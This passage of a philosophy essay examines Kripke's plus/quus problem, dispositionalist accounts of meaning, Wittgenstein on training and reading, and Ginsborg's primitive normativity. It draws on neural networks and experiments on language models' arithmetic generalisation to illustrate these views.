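How much this objection adds depends on what "should" means. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, follows Anandi Hattiangadi in separating standards from prescriptions. If someone means addition by "+", then 5 is an incorrect answer to 68 + 57, but this alone doesn't require her to avoid incorrect answers. If "should" expresses only a standard, the objection is about where that standard comes from, and the case of Smith had already raised that question. On a stronger reading, meaning addition gives her a reason to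 answer 125. Lane thinks dispositionalists have an obvious reply to this, which is that anyone who wants to communicate has a practical reason to be consistent.

The objection can also be read as being about guidance. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, says that a word's meaning must guide the speaker and make her use of the word rational from her own point of view. He agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't do this, because they only determine what she will do. However, he thinks the requirement applies to intentional actions such as using a word, and not to all mental representation. Acting intentionally already involves representing things, so not all representing can be an intentional action.

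If Reiland is right, a dispositional account of what C computes can't be faulted because C's weights don't guide it, since nobody supposes that C acts intentionally. But on any view that requires someone following a norm to have the norm as her reason, such an account would leave out what distinguishes following a norm from conforming to it. A dispositionalist could therefore explain what a network computes without explaining how a person follows a rule.

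### Choosing the right conditions

An obvious reply to the objection about mistakes is to count only the answers the woman would give when rested, sober and attentive. Andrea Guardo has asked why these answers should count and the tired ones should not. It would be circular to answer that she gets sums right when she is rested, the reply Berg reports as tempting, because her dispositions were supposed to explain what getting sums right is.

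Appealing to ideal conditions is still circular. A dispositionalist might say that a speaker with unlimited time, memory and attention would give the sum. Kripke answers that she would do so only if she meant addition, and that if she meant quaddition, she would give the quaddition result instead. Berg thinks there is a deeper problem than this hidden reference to what she meant. The account assumes that ideal conditions would bring out a correct answer, but doesn't explain what makes it correct. He notes that an account based on community agreement, whatever its faults, at least provides a standard.

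Another reply is that the woman is disposed to correct herself. Paul Coates proposed that speakers have second-order dispositions to maintain consistency in their ordinary dispositions to use words, much as a thermostat maintains a steady temperature in a room. A slip would then be an answer she is disposed to withdraw.

Toribio, in *Meaning, dispositions and normativity*, objects that this mechanism can regulate the ordinary dispositions only if there is an independent way to identify them, and the sceptic denies that there is. Suppose the woman says that 19 + 19 is 38 on Monday and 28 on Tuesday. Her answers are inconsistent if she was following one rule for addition on both days, but they are consistent with a rule that requires carrying only through Monday. Even if the answers are inconsistent, that doesn't determine which one she should withdraw. A network could use a second set of weights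 to check the outputs of the first, but if the second set is D's, it will change C's 125 to 5.

Self-correction explains some of people's behavior, since those who check their work behave differently from those who don't, but it doesn't establish which changes are improvements.

### Warren's account

In the most discussed recent version of dispositionalism, Jared Warren (2020) tries to distinguish a speaker's mistakes from what she means without using words like "correct". As Berg sets it out, someone means addition by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable in normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her interferes with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is general if she answers with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. It is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes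 more independent attempts.

Warren accounts for enormous sums with composite dispositions, which are built out of simple ones. Even if a sum is too long for a person to finish, she may be disposed to do each small step in it, such as adding two digits and carrying one. Warren admits that this works only if he can also solve the problem of error.

Warren's critics argue that the conditions presuppose the norm they are meant to explain. Berg observes that the woman would answer differently without oxygen, yet nobody says that oxygen interferes with her thinking. To decide what interferes, we seem to need some idea of how she ought to think. Warren responds by appealing to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved, so his account depends partly on selection history.

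Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu raise a different problem. Suppose the woman meant some quus-like function all along but kept making mistakes that led her to always give the sum. Her dispositions would be just as general and stable as those of someone who meant addition. To exclude this case, Warren would have to define normal situations as ones in which she answers correctly, which is circular.

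Warren can reply that the case is impossible, because meaning addition is nothing more than being disposed in this way. The objection assumes that someone could have this disposition without meaning addition, which he denies. To be decisive, it needs a case in which someone clearly has the disposition but does not mean addition.

Smith may be such a case. His failure to carry is general and stable, and it need not result from anything interfering with his thinking. Warren's conditions therefore seem to imply that Smith has his own function and computes it without error. This conclusion is tolerable if Smith lives alone on an island, but much harder to accept if he learned arithmetic at school and would be embarrassed to see his answers next to everyone else's.

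Berg objects to the stability condition using a function that works like quaddition on every attempt whose number is prime and like addition on the rest. A woman who answers 125 to 68 + 57 every time departs from this function on her second, third, fifth and seventh attempts, and on every later prime-numbered attempt. But primes become rarer as numbers grow, with 25 among the first 100 numbers, 168 among the first 1,000 and 78,498 among the first million. The proportion of her answers that depart from the function therefore approaches zero, so she meets the stability condition for both this function and addition.

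Warren can't choose between the functions by closeness of fit alone, because the function that fits a person's answers best is always the one that includes her mistakes. So it isn't enough for him to reply that addition fits all her answers, while the strange function fits only most of them.

Network D meets Warren's conditions. It always gives the same output for the same input, so its answer of 5 is fully general and stable. The conditions would exclude only outputs that result from damage. If D means anything, it means the function that its weights compute, so its answer is wrong only by the teacher's standard. A dispositionalist could accept this, but would then have to say that any trained learner who seems to have thoroughly misunderstood the lesson has actually learned a different one.

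Lane thinks all these accounts already assume too much when they describe the woman's response to "+" on different occasions, because this presupposes that different marks or noises are the same sign. Wittgenstein noticed that the question of how to go on arises even for the series 2, 2, 2, 2, because someone continuing it must know what counts as writing the same figure again. Engineers answer this question for an artificial network in advance when they decide how to encode its inputs, but a child has to learn the answer.

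### The simpler rule

Most people's first reaction to quus is that it's a silly rule, and David Lewis thought this reaction had some merit. On his view, someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, which someone who quadds does not. Quaddition is less natural than addition, or in his words "worse by a disjunction", though addition is not perfectly natural either. If our thoughts are about the most natural things that fit our usage, the woman meant addition. Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions. James Shaw has since defended a similar solution that uses only our everyday idea of a regular continuation.

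Training can favour simplicity too. Engineers often add a small penalty for large weights, called weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. In network D, the lessons keep the weights on x1 and x2 close to 1, but nothing holds the weight on x3 at −120. As it shrinks towards zero, D comes to compute a simpler function that still fits the lessons, and its answer to 68 + 57 rises from 5 to nearly 125.

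This explains why a learner might go on as we do, but it doesn't show that doing so is correct. If a school taught quaddition but always ran out of time before reaching 57, a pupil who answered 125 would have found the simplest rule that fits her lessons, yet she would be wrong by the school's standard. Lewis could say that a teacher's intentions are part of the evidence about which rule was taught. This seems right, but then simplicity alone doesn't determine which rule it was.

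### An older dispute about rules

Kripke's question is different from a 1980s dispute about whether networks contain rules, though the two are easily confused. That dispute centred on Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on several hundred more, most of them regular. Soon after the change, the network produced regularised forms like "broked" for verbs it had previously got right. They then tested it on 86 less common verbs that were not in its training set, and it handled many of them well. They concluded that behaviour can look rule-governed even though the mechanism behind it contains no explicit rule.

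Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the network over-regularised because Rumelhart and McClelland had abruptly changed the mix of verbs, and that nothing similar happens to the speech children hear. They also collected its stranger answers to new verbs, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". Since the network received only the sounds of a verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. It could also learn patterns that no human language uses, such as reversing all the sounds in a word. They thought that speakers use a rule for regular verbs and memorise irregular ones.

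Both sides agreed that "mailed" is right and "membled" is wrong, but they disagreed about the mechanism that produces the right forms. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) contrasts this older debate, in which linguistic research fixed the target rules, with Kripke's argument, which concerns what determines the target.

Therefore, even if Pinker and Prince were right and every English speaker had the instruction "add -ed" in her head, that would not answer Kripke. The sceptic could still ask what makes the instruction mean that she should add "-ed" to every regular verb, not just those she meets before her fiftieth birthday. If Rumelhart and McClelland were right instead, that would not prove the sceptic's case, because a network without explicit rules may still have dispositions that settle every case.

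### Longer sums in language models

Barman and colleagues ran a version of Kripke's example as an experiment, using the length of the numbers as the limit instead of 57. They trained six pretrained language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
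|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Occasional mistakes can't explain these falls in accuracy. If a model applied the same procedure to every column and sometimes made a mistake, its accuracy would decline gradually as the numbers got longer. At the error rate Lucie-7B had within its training range, it should still have got well over 90% of the slightly longer sums right.

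The researchers then tried six remedies, three of them on addition. For the three smallest models, they replaced the usual handling of numbers with a component that stores and produces digits column by column. This raised accuracy to at least 99% at the trained lengths and about 59% just beyond them, but accuracy remained below 2% at three or four extra digits. For the larger models, they kept ordinary text and added numerical information during training. Lucie-7B then reached 33.6% just beyond its trained lengths and 8.2% further out. The most successful remedy, tested on Qwen3-0.6B, labelled each digit with its column and raised accuracy at three or four extra digits from 0% to 34.2%.

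They tested the other three on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to assume the statement is true, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. They also trained small models from scratch to write out each step of this procedure, and replaced a standard component that determines how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input. Stating the procedure helped with short and moderate sequences, and writing out the steps meant that accuracy fell only at longer lengths, but none of the six remedies eliminated the fall.

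The column labels are the most interesting of these. They make some continuations of the lessons easier to learn than others, much as weight decay does for network D, but they don't specify how to add, since they contain no instruction for carrying. Barman and colleagues themselves attribute their result mostly to this bias.

In another experiment, they put a complete procedure for addition in the prompt and asked models to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit sums. Occasional slips would produce a roughly similar decline, since a model that gets 90% right at five digits and slips equally often in each column would get about 48% right at 35. But only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560 it gave the right answer, 96,460, but the steps it recorded lead to 100,000, so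 it did not get the answer by the procedure it appeared to be carrying out.

These results don't show how the most capable current systems add. The largest model in the experiments has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, and they note that tools or training on intermediate steps might extend the range.

The results bear on the objection about finite dispositions. When applied to people, the objection can sound like a technicality because the numbers beyond their reach are so large. For Lucie-7B, those numbers begin at 31 digits, and anyone can observe how it responds to them. The experiments also help with the question of errors because they distinguish a model that makes mistakes from one whose answers follow a different pattern.

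Barman and colleagues go further and say that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse. I think this misreads Kripke. His sceptic makes no prediction about behaviour, and he raises his doubt about a woman who answers 125. If a model had added 34-digit numbers perfectly, he would have moved the point at which quus starts to differ from plus. The collapse is good evidence that these models had not learned to add in the ordinary sense in which many schoolchildren have. But it is evidence only because the researchers scored the answers against the true sums, and so had already decided which function the models were supposed to compute.

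### Algorithms in the weights

Researchers can sometimes examine how a network produces its answers. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that had learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. At first it got those pairs right and failed on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. Much later in training, it began to get the others right.

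By studying the weights, they found that the network had come to treat numbers as angles. For a handful of whole numbers k, it computes sines and cosines of the two inputs, a and b, and combines them with standard trigonometric identities. For each possible answer c, this gives terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Such a term reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. The network adds up the terms for its different values of k and picks the c with the highest total.

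This is very strong evidence about which rule the network learned. It shows that the network doesn't look up its answers, and it explains why 30% of the cases were enough. It also gives the dispositionalist what Warren needs, a few simple operations that together produce all the answers. The objection about finite dispositions doesn't arise, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs and anyone can check them all.

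Researchers have not found anything so tidy in large language models. Barman and colleagues cite Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that such models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. Barman and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B, and their results show that a good internal representation may guarantee little. After ordinary training, they could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal activity only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Extra numerical training raised this to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed.

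Even here, as with "broked", the weights alone don't show which outputs were mistakes. Nanda and colleagues could call the early answers to untrained pairs wrong because they had chosen modular addition as the task. If they had wanted a network that only memorised the table, they could have said it went wrong later.

Kripke considered whether a person might be like an adding machine, whose workings embody the addition function. He replied that gears slip and wires melt, and that a machine with slipping gears still computes some function. It counts as broken because its designer wanted a different one. An algorithm read from a network's weights shows in precise detail what the network does, but we still have to know what the designer wanted before we can call any of its outputs malfunctions. The sceptic can then ask the same question about the designer's intentions that he asked about "+".

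## What training alone gives a learner

A designer's intentions can't be the original source of a standard, because the designer also had to learn what "+" means. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953; fourth edition, 2009), Wittgenstein says that a child learns her first words through training, not explanation. His word for this training, *Abrichtung*, is one German speakers use for training animals. A beginner can't follow an explanation because she doesn't yet have the words for it. Norms may well be learned patterns if training alone can give her a norm, but if it gives her only a habit that matches a norm, something else has to turn the habit into rule-following.

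### Builders, a pupil and a signpost

In Wittgenstein's simplest example, a builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings him a stone of that kind. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe with no other language. The adults train their children to do this work, use these words as they do it, and react to the words as others do. As part of the training, a teacher points to a slab and says "slab". Wittgenstein doesn't call this a definition, because the child can't yet ask what anything is called.

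In *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, Simpson (2013) explains why a definition would be useless to a child who has not yet been trained. If someone points at a cat and says "cat", the child would need to know whether the word is for an animal, a species or anything that moves. She would also need to know that people use pointing to define words. Training has to provide this background first. Adults nudge, encourage and redirect the child, starting from reactions she already has, until she reacts as they do.

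Wittgenstein asks whether a child who brings a slab when she hears "slab" understands the word. He answers that pointing to a slab helped, but only together with the rest of her instruction, and that with different instruction the same pointing would have produced a different understanding. Similarly, a rod is a brake lever only when it is connected to the rest of the brake. The promise network's weights could likewise be used to control a heater, and its output is a verdict on a promise only because a teacher reads it as one.

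Wittgenstein describes a pupil whose teacher has taught him to write number series. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he answers, "But I went on in the same way!" Repeating the examples doesn't help. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Kripke based his sceptical argument on examples like this, but they also show, more simply, that training works only on learners who already tend to go on from examples as their teachers do.

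Later, Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with what a walker does. One answer is that someone trained her to react to it in a certain way, and now she does. An imagined critic objects that this explains only what caused her to go by the signpost, not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has also indicated a custom, since a person goes by a signpost only where people have an established use for signposts. He adds that there could not have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule.

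Because there is a custom of following signs, a walker who turns left at a sign pointing right has misread it, even if her training caused her to turn left. An engineer could also train a network to turn left at a purple square, which nobody uses as a sign. The network may fail to do what the engineer wants, but it can't misread the square, because purple squares have no established use.

But a custom could still be only a regularity across more people, like everyone's habit of brushing their teeth in the evening. Simpson quotes the philosopher Meredith Williams, who says that standards must be part of ways of behaving that are regular, lasting and independent of any individual's say-so. This view explains how one walker can be wrong about a signpost, but not how everyone could be wrong, or why departing from the usual practice is a mistake and not just unusual.

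### The first word a pupil reads

Wittgenstein discusses reading (§§156–171) between the passages on the builders and the "+2" pupil. By reading he means only saying aloud what is on the page, whether or not the reader understands it. He imagines a trainer who teaches people to do this as if they were reading machines. An untrained pupil makes random sounds when he sees a word, and occasionally the sound is right. A bystander says the pupil is reading, but the trainer says it was an accident. The pupil then keeps getting the next words right, and after a while the trainer says, "Now he can read!"

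Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense here to ask whether the trainer was wrong about that first word, or which word was the first the pupil read. The trainer uses "reading" for a way of reacting to written signs, and the change she noticed was in the pupil's behaviour. We could stipulate an answer, for instance that the first word read is the first in the first run of fifty correct words. We could also use "reading" for a special experience and ask when the pupil first had it, but that is not how the trainer uses the word.

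Wittgenstein considers the objection that we can't identify the first word a learner read only because we know too little about the brain. According to this objection, if we could watch training form connections in the brain, we would see when the reading connection was complete. He replies that we don't know there is such a moment, and only find it natural to picture the change that way.

We can observe training directly in an artificial network. After *n* sweeps, the original promise network's output for an unexcused breach is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. With the earlier threshold of 0.5, the network counts as having learned the case on the third sweep. A threshold of 0.9 moves that to the ninth sweep, and 0.99 to the seventeenth. The weights don't determine which threshold to use, so choosing one is like choosing the run of fifty words.

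The network's verdict on a released breach is even more like the pupil's first word. The blank network got this case right by accident, while the trained network gets it right because the negative weight on the release cancels the positive weight on the breach. If we say that the network began to excuse released breaches at the first correction, we must also say that a network with weights of 0.0001 and −0.0001 already excuses them.

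A learner can therefore come to follow a norm without there being an exact moment when it starts. Even if no single weight change could turn conforming to a norm into following it, a series of changes might. If the lack of a single decisive change ruled this out, it would also rule out anyone learning to read. But this doesn't show that enough weight changes would turn conforming into following.

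Wittgenstein's example also counts against the snap-on model, in which a learner suddenly grasps a rule. In saying that the pupil can read, the trainer relies on how the pupil continues, so a single correct word could not have shown this ability, even if it had appeared overnight. This supports Turner's doubt that Wittgenstein held the snap-on model.

Reading in this thin sense doesn't require understanding, however, and following a norm may require the norm to be the learner's reason. Even then, it may be just as hard to find the first occasion on which it was her reason. For example, a child who at first keeps promises to avoid a scolding may gradually come to keep them because she promised.

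### What reading consists in

Wittgenstein concludes that we use "read" for a family of cases and that the criteria differ with the circumstances. A natural way to distinguish reading from pretending to read is to say that the reader derives the sounds from the letters, while the pretender has learned them by heart. Wittgenstein agrees that this fits a pupil who has learned a rule for each letter. A pupil who copies a text by writing b for A, c for B and so on also looks like he is deriving. But if he keeps changing his scheme as he goes along, it becomes hard to say how his procedure differs from a random one. Wittgenstein compares the search for what deriving really is to stripping an artichoke of its leaves to find the real artichoke.

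A feeling can't be the criterion for reading either. Wittgenstein imagines a fluent reader who is given a drug and reads a text he has never seen, but feels as if he were reciting it from memory. We would still say he was reading. Another man, also drugged, sees signs from no known alphabet and pronounces words with all the sensations of reading. People might disagree about whether he is reading, but his sensations wouldn't settle it.

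### How training makes teaching possible

Huemer (2006), in *The transition from causes to norms*, asks how children come to take part in rule-governed practices if they start life in a world of causes. He finds a sharp distinction in Wittgenstein between training and teaching. Adults first condition young children to react to specific stimuli in specific ways, and this training then allows the children to acquire concepts and follow rules.

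Huemer thinks this picture depends on a strong analogy between concepts and capacities. It would be hard to see how conditioning could give someone the concept of green if having that concept meant having a special item in one's mind. If having it is more like being able to swim, it's much less surprising that drill can lead to it, and that there is no exact moment when the learner acquires it.

A parent who praises a child for keeping one promise and frowns when she breaks another is training her. If he later tells her that she needn't keep a promise because her friend has released her from it, he is teaching her, and she can understand him only because of the earlier training. Similarly, Barman and colleagues could tell a language model to switch its answer at the first counterexample only because previous training had made it responsive to instructions. The promise network could not have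 responded to instructions.

Between training and full competence, a child says things that sound like judgments but can't yet do much of what someone making a judgment can do. Williams argued in 1994 that during this period the child counts as making judgments and requests only by "a courtesy extended to the learner by those who have already mastered the practice". When a toddler says "slab" on seeing a slab, the adults treat it as a report, correct it if it's false and act on it if it's true. In *Normative Naturalism* (2010), she tries to reconcile causes and norms through the same relation between novice and master. She argues that sophisticated uses of language rest on "a bedrock of normative similarity judgments", which are easiest to see when a child is learning to speak or having a first arithmetic lesson.

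On this account, other people apply norms to a child before she has grasped any. The account also explains why her training history alone seems to leave something out. A record of the sounds she heard and made would not include the fact that the adults took her "slab" as a report.

People extend a similar courtesy to the promise network when they read its output as a verdict. A child can become a master and extend the courtesy to others, but nothing in the network's training would lead it to treat anyone's output as a verdict.

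It is harder to see where the first masters came from, since masters could not all have depended on earlier ones. Huemer points out that Wittgenstein discusses how an individual child learns to speak, but not how rule-governed behaviour evolved. Huemer doesn't regard this as a shortcoming, because he thinks it reflects an approach that is naturalistic in a wide sense. That may be a fair defence of Wittgenstein, but finding out whether norms are anything more than patterns passed on by training requires asking how they began.

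### Networks as models of Wittgenstein's learner

Wittgenstein's beginner learns from examples and corrections before she knows any rules, and so do networks. In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Mills argued that Wittgenstein and connectionism complement each other, because connectionism can explain features of language that Wittgenstein only describes. One is family resemblance. Wittgenstein denied that all games have something in common and compared them to members of a family, who resemble one another in different ways. Smolensky, whose Harmony work Turner relied on, described something similar in networks. In his example, a network represents coffee with a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context, such as whether the coffee is in a cup or a can. These patterns overlap, but no common core defines them all.

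Mills saw further similarities. People can follow the order "stand roughly there" even though it doesn't specify an exact spot. Networks can also handle vagueness because they can respond to an unfamiliar use of a word by its similarity to familiar uses, while a program with strict definitions may fail. The past-tense network learned to add "-ed" from corrections alone, much as Wittgenstein's pupils learn to continue a series.

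Early networks were in some respects poor models of children, because they needed a great many corrected examples, while a child may learn ten or more new words a day. Some newer networks represent symbols as vectors, long lists of numbers that they can combine in new ways. Without explicit rules, such networks can solve Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver must find the figure that completes a pattern. Their defenders see this as a model of what Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on.

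Wittgenstein's account of training has some affinity with connectionism, but less than it seems. He said that the trainer's concept of reading was independent of any mechanism. A pupil with explicit rules in his brain could therefore learn to read in the trainer's sense as well as one whose brain works like a connectionist network. Wittgenstein's remarks undermine the assumption that a competent speaker must have rules inside him, but they can't show that he has none.

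The training Wittgenstein describes also involves much more than adjusting responses to inputs, since the children fetch stones for people who need them. More importantly for norms, a connectionist model explains only the causal connection in the signpost example. Even a perfect model of the walker's brain would explain only what caused her to turn right, so Wittgenstein's critic could raise the same objection to it.

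### The child and the parrot

Custom and courtesy are both outside the learner, but Hannah Ginsborg, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the learner herself also contributes something normative, even before she knows any rules. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg 2011), she describes a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people. The child can't answer "What is 40 plus 2?" and may have no idea what each step has in common with the one before. After 40, she says "42", and an adult asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". The child is surprised, and insists that 42 comes next, or belongs there.

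Ginsborg takes the child's insistence at face value. The child thinks 42 is appropriate, given the numbers she has already said, but not because it conforms to a rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. She gives a similar example of a child who doesn't yet have the concept of green but puts green objects in a box. It seems to the child that the green spoon belongs there and the blue one doesn't.

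Ginsborg thinks two things explain why a trained parrot says "green" when it sees something green. One is the training, which is why it says "green" and not "grün". The other is an innate tendency to go on from the training in one way instead of another. If all the objects in the lessons were green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot would still say "green" when shown a translucent green cup or a green apple. The lessons are also consistent with saying "green" only for opaque, inedible green things, so the parrot's innate tendency must explain why it doesn't do that.

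The same two factors explain why the child says "42". Unlike the parrot, the child also regards her response as appropriate, but Ginsborg doesn't think that this sense of appropriateness causes the response. The child regards 42 as appropriate because her natural tendencies lead her to it.

Ginsborg considers two other interpretations and admits that she can't definitively rule out either. One is that the child is like the parrot but with more refined feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. The other is that the child already grasps the rule "add two" but can't put it into words. Ginsborg objects that both make it hard to see how counting could help a child learn the rule. If the child had to grasp the rule to count, counting couldn't be how she came to grasp it. If she had only a parrot's disposition, we would have no reason to expect it to lead to a concept. But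 if green things already seem to her to belong together, she can come to realise what they have in common.

Ginsborg, in *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), finds the same idea in Wittgenstein. She criticises John McDowell for saying that someone who continues a series is putting an understanding of "add 2" into practice. Wittgenstein's learner is a pupil whose teacher started by guiding his hand as he wrote the numerals from 0 to 9. Wittgenstein also describes a game in which B has to clap whenever A does, which Ginsborg says a baby could learn. Wittgenstein says that teaching someone to continue a series without stating its law forms "a substratum" for the meaning of algebraic rules. In Ginsborg's view, learning to go on comes first and makes it possible to learn rules.

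### An answer to the sceptic

Ginsborg uses this idea to repair the dispositional account of meaning. In her view, a woman means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and to regard each such answer as appropriate to her past uses of the sign. If she forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115, she has failed to do what she was disposed to do, just like salt that fails to dissolve. But she has also failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make her answer a mistake.

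The definition would be circular if "appropriate" already meant "correct according to a rule", so Ginsborg distinguishes the two. A child who takes 42 to be appropriate must deny that 43 is, but she need not think that another child who says "43" has made a mistake, since he may be saying a number at random. Someone can make a mistake only if they are following a rule or have a disposition of the kind Ginsborg describes.

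In *Going on as one ought* (2020), Ginsborg argues that Kripke also connected meaning with going on as one ought. But he thought a speaker could justify going on in a certain way only by appealing to what she had meant. Ginsborg reverses this order. If the woman can say that 125 fits her earlier answers without first knowing what she meant, the sceptic can't undermine her confidence by suggesting she meant quaddition.

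Two learners may disagree about what fits, and a child who says "43" after 40 may feel just as sure as one who says "42". Ginsborg replies that 42 is appropriate and 43 isn't, and that this intuition outweighs the theoretical thought that the two children are in the same position. She offers no neutral principle to decide between them. She also considers a child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The whole series consists of the neighbours of the Mersenne primes 3, 7, 31 and 127, so the child has found a real pattern and may be a genius. Ginsborg says that this child, unlike one who says "10", owes us an explanation.

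This convincingly describes how we treat the two answers, but it explains less well why one of them is right, because we share our sense of what fits with most other people, and Ginsborg herself traces it to the nature of our species. If another species naturally took 43 to be the next number, its members would dismiss our intuition just as confidently. She could reply that this doesn't make them right, but she would then be relying on the intuition that the other species lacks.

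### A network with a confidence score

Suppose a network has learned from examples to continue series. After 40, its only options are "42", "43" and "44", which it scores 6, 2 and 0. A standard formula turns these scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. The shares are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, so the network outputs "42" with 98% confidence.

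The 98% figure only measures how strongly the network favours "42", so it doesn't make the network more like Ginsborg's child than like her parrot. A parrot might likewise say "green" at once when it sees grass and hesitate over something turquoise.

An engineer could also add a second output and train it to predict whether the teacher will accept each answer. The network would then produce information about its answers, but that information would be a forecast of the teacher's behaviour. This would be closer to the interpretation that the child only expects an adult's approval.

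In people too, being confident about something is different from taking it to be appropriate. A gambler may be 98% sure that a loaded die will land on six without thinking that six is the appropriate result. A child counting by sevens for the first time may be very unsure whether 42 comes after 35, yet still think that some number belongs there. Her doubt is about which number fits, so she must already have some idea of what it means for a number to fit.

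A network might still have the attitude Ginsborg describes. She attributes it to the child mainly because the child is surprised by "43" and insists on "42". A network could learn to object to "43" in similar words, but its objection would be weak evidence of the attitude if it had only learned which words to produce. Ginsborg offers no test that would distinguish a sense of what fits from a well-trained imitation of one, and a confidence score can't distinguish them either.

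### Whether the sense of fit does any work

If the child would have said "42" anyway, her sense that it fits may seem to make no difference. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen (2015) objects that Ginsborg only asserts that speakers have an awareness that parrots lack. She thinks this comes close to saying that speakers understand because they have the ability to understand. She also asks how a child gets from sensing what is appropriate to grasping what is correct, since grasping correctness requires a contrast with incorrect uses.

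Ginsborg's best answer is that the sense of fit matters to what the child can learn next, even if it doesn't explain what she says now. This gives the sense of fit more of a role, but it is a claim about learning, and Ginsborg supports it mainly by arguing that the alternatives fail. A child might first learn to sort, then learn the word "green" from other people's corrections, and only then begin to feel that some things belong together. Wittgenstein's drugged readers also suggest that feeling one is doing something properly and actually doing it can each occur without the other.

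The opposite objection is that if the sense of fit plays any role, the child must already be following a rule. Ginsborg grants that the child's brain may contain some representation of "add two", but says the child has no access to it and so can't base a claim on it. She also resists the suggestion that the child takes 42 to be appropriate because it is the same kind of step as before, because the child would then need the rule "go on in the same way", and the sceptic could ask what she meant by "same".

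Ginsborg accepts that a child who reliably counts by twos, and takes each step to be appropriate, thereby grasps the rule. It may follow that whenever such a child takes a step to be appropriate, she is also applying a rule. Ginsborg says that this doesn't make the account circular, because the disposition and the sense of appropriateness explain the grasp of the rule and not the other way round. This is a fair reply, because one thing can explain another even if the two always occur together. Heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, for example, but the motion still explains the heat.

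The idea of appropriateness might itself seem to need a rule for its use, but Ginsborg treats it as a special case because having the idea doesn't seem to depend on being able to go on using a word for it. She admits that she has to accept at least one attitude she can't explain in non-normative terms. So even if her account succeeds, it doesn't reduce norms to training, because it explains rules by training, natural tendencies and a sense of fit that is already normative.

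### Past uses that contain mistakes

Alexander Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, argues that past uses can't play the role Ginsborg gives them unless we already know what they meant. Ginsborg counts as a person's past uses everything the person has said or heard others say with the word, and Miller's first objection is that nobody can remember more than a small part of that. Most people couldn't list their uses of "+" in the last 24 hours, so it seems far-fetched to say that they know what fits those uses. The effects of a use can outlast the memory of it, as they do in a network's weights, but this only explains why the woman says "125", not how she could judge that 125 fits a history she has forgotten.

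Miller also asks how two people with different histories could both be obliged to answer 125. This problem seems less serious, because different histories can support the same continuation. One child may have practised counting by twos up to 20 and another up to 30, but saying 42 after 40 would still be natural for both.

His last, harder problem is that real children make mistakes, so a child's past counting may include a stretch such as 12, 14, 15, 16, 18. If we say 42 is still appropriate after 40 because the 15 was a slip, we seem to rely on what the child meant or was supposed to be doing, not just on what she said.

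A network can learn the right verdict despite its teacher's rare slips, without any information about what the teacher meant. Suppose the teacher of the original promise network gives the wrong target, 0, in one of every twenty lessons on unexcused breaches. With a small learning rate, the output for an unexcused breach settles near 0.95, so the verdict is still "wrong". Ginsborg could say that a child's sense of what fits is similarly insensitive to an occasional 15.

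But this method only discounts whatever is rare. If the teacher gave the wrong target in nineteen lessons out of twenty, the network would discount the correct target. Smith, the man who never carries, raises the same problem. He thinks his answers are appropriate, and they fit nearly all the sums he has done. For his sense of fit to show that he is mistaken, it would have to draw on the sums he has seen other people do and give their answers more weight than his own.

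## Correction by other people as the source of norms

Other people can tell Smith that he has forgotten to carry when adding. Their correction seems to give him a standard that he can fail to meet, which neither his dispositions nor his sense of what fits could provide. But his critics also learned to add through training, and their correction is one more event that changes what he does. Anyone who bases norms on correction has to explain why being corrected shows that Smith is wrong, and not just that he differs from the majority.

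### Trainers and trainees

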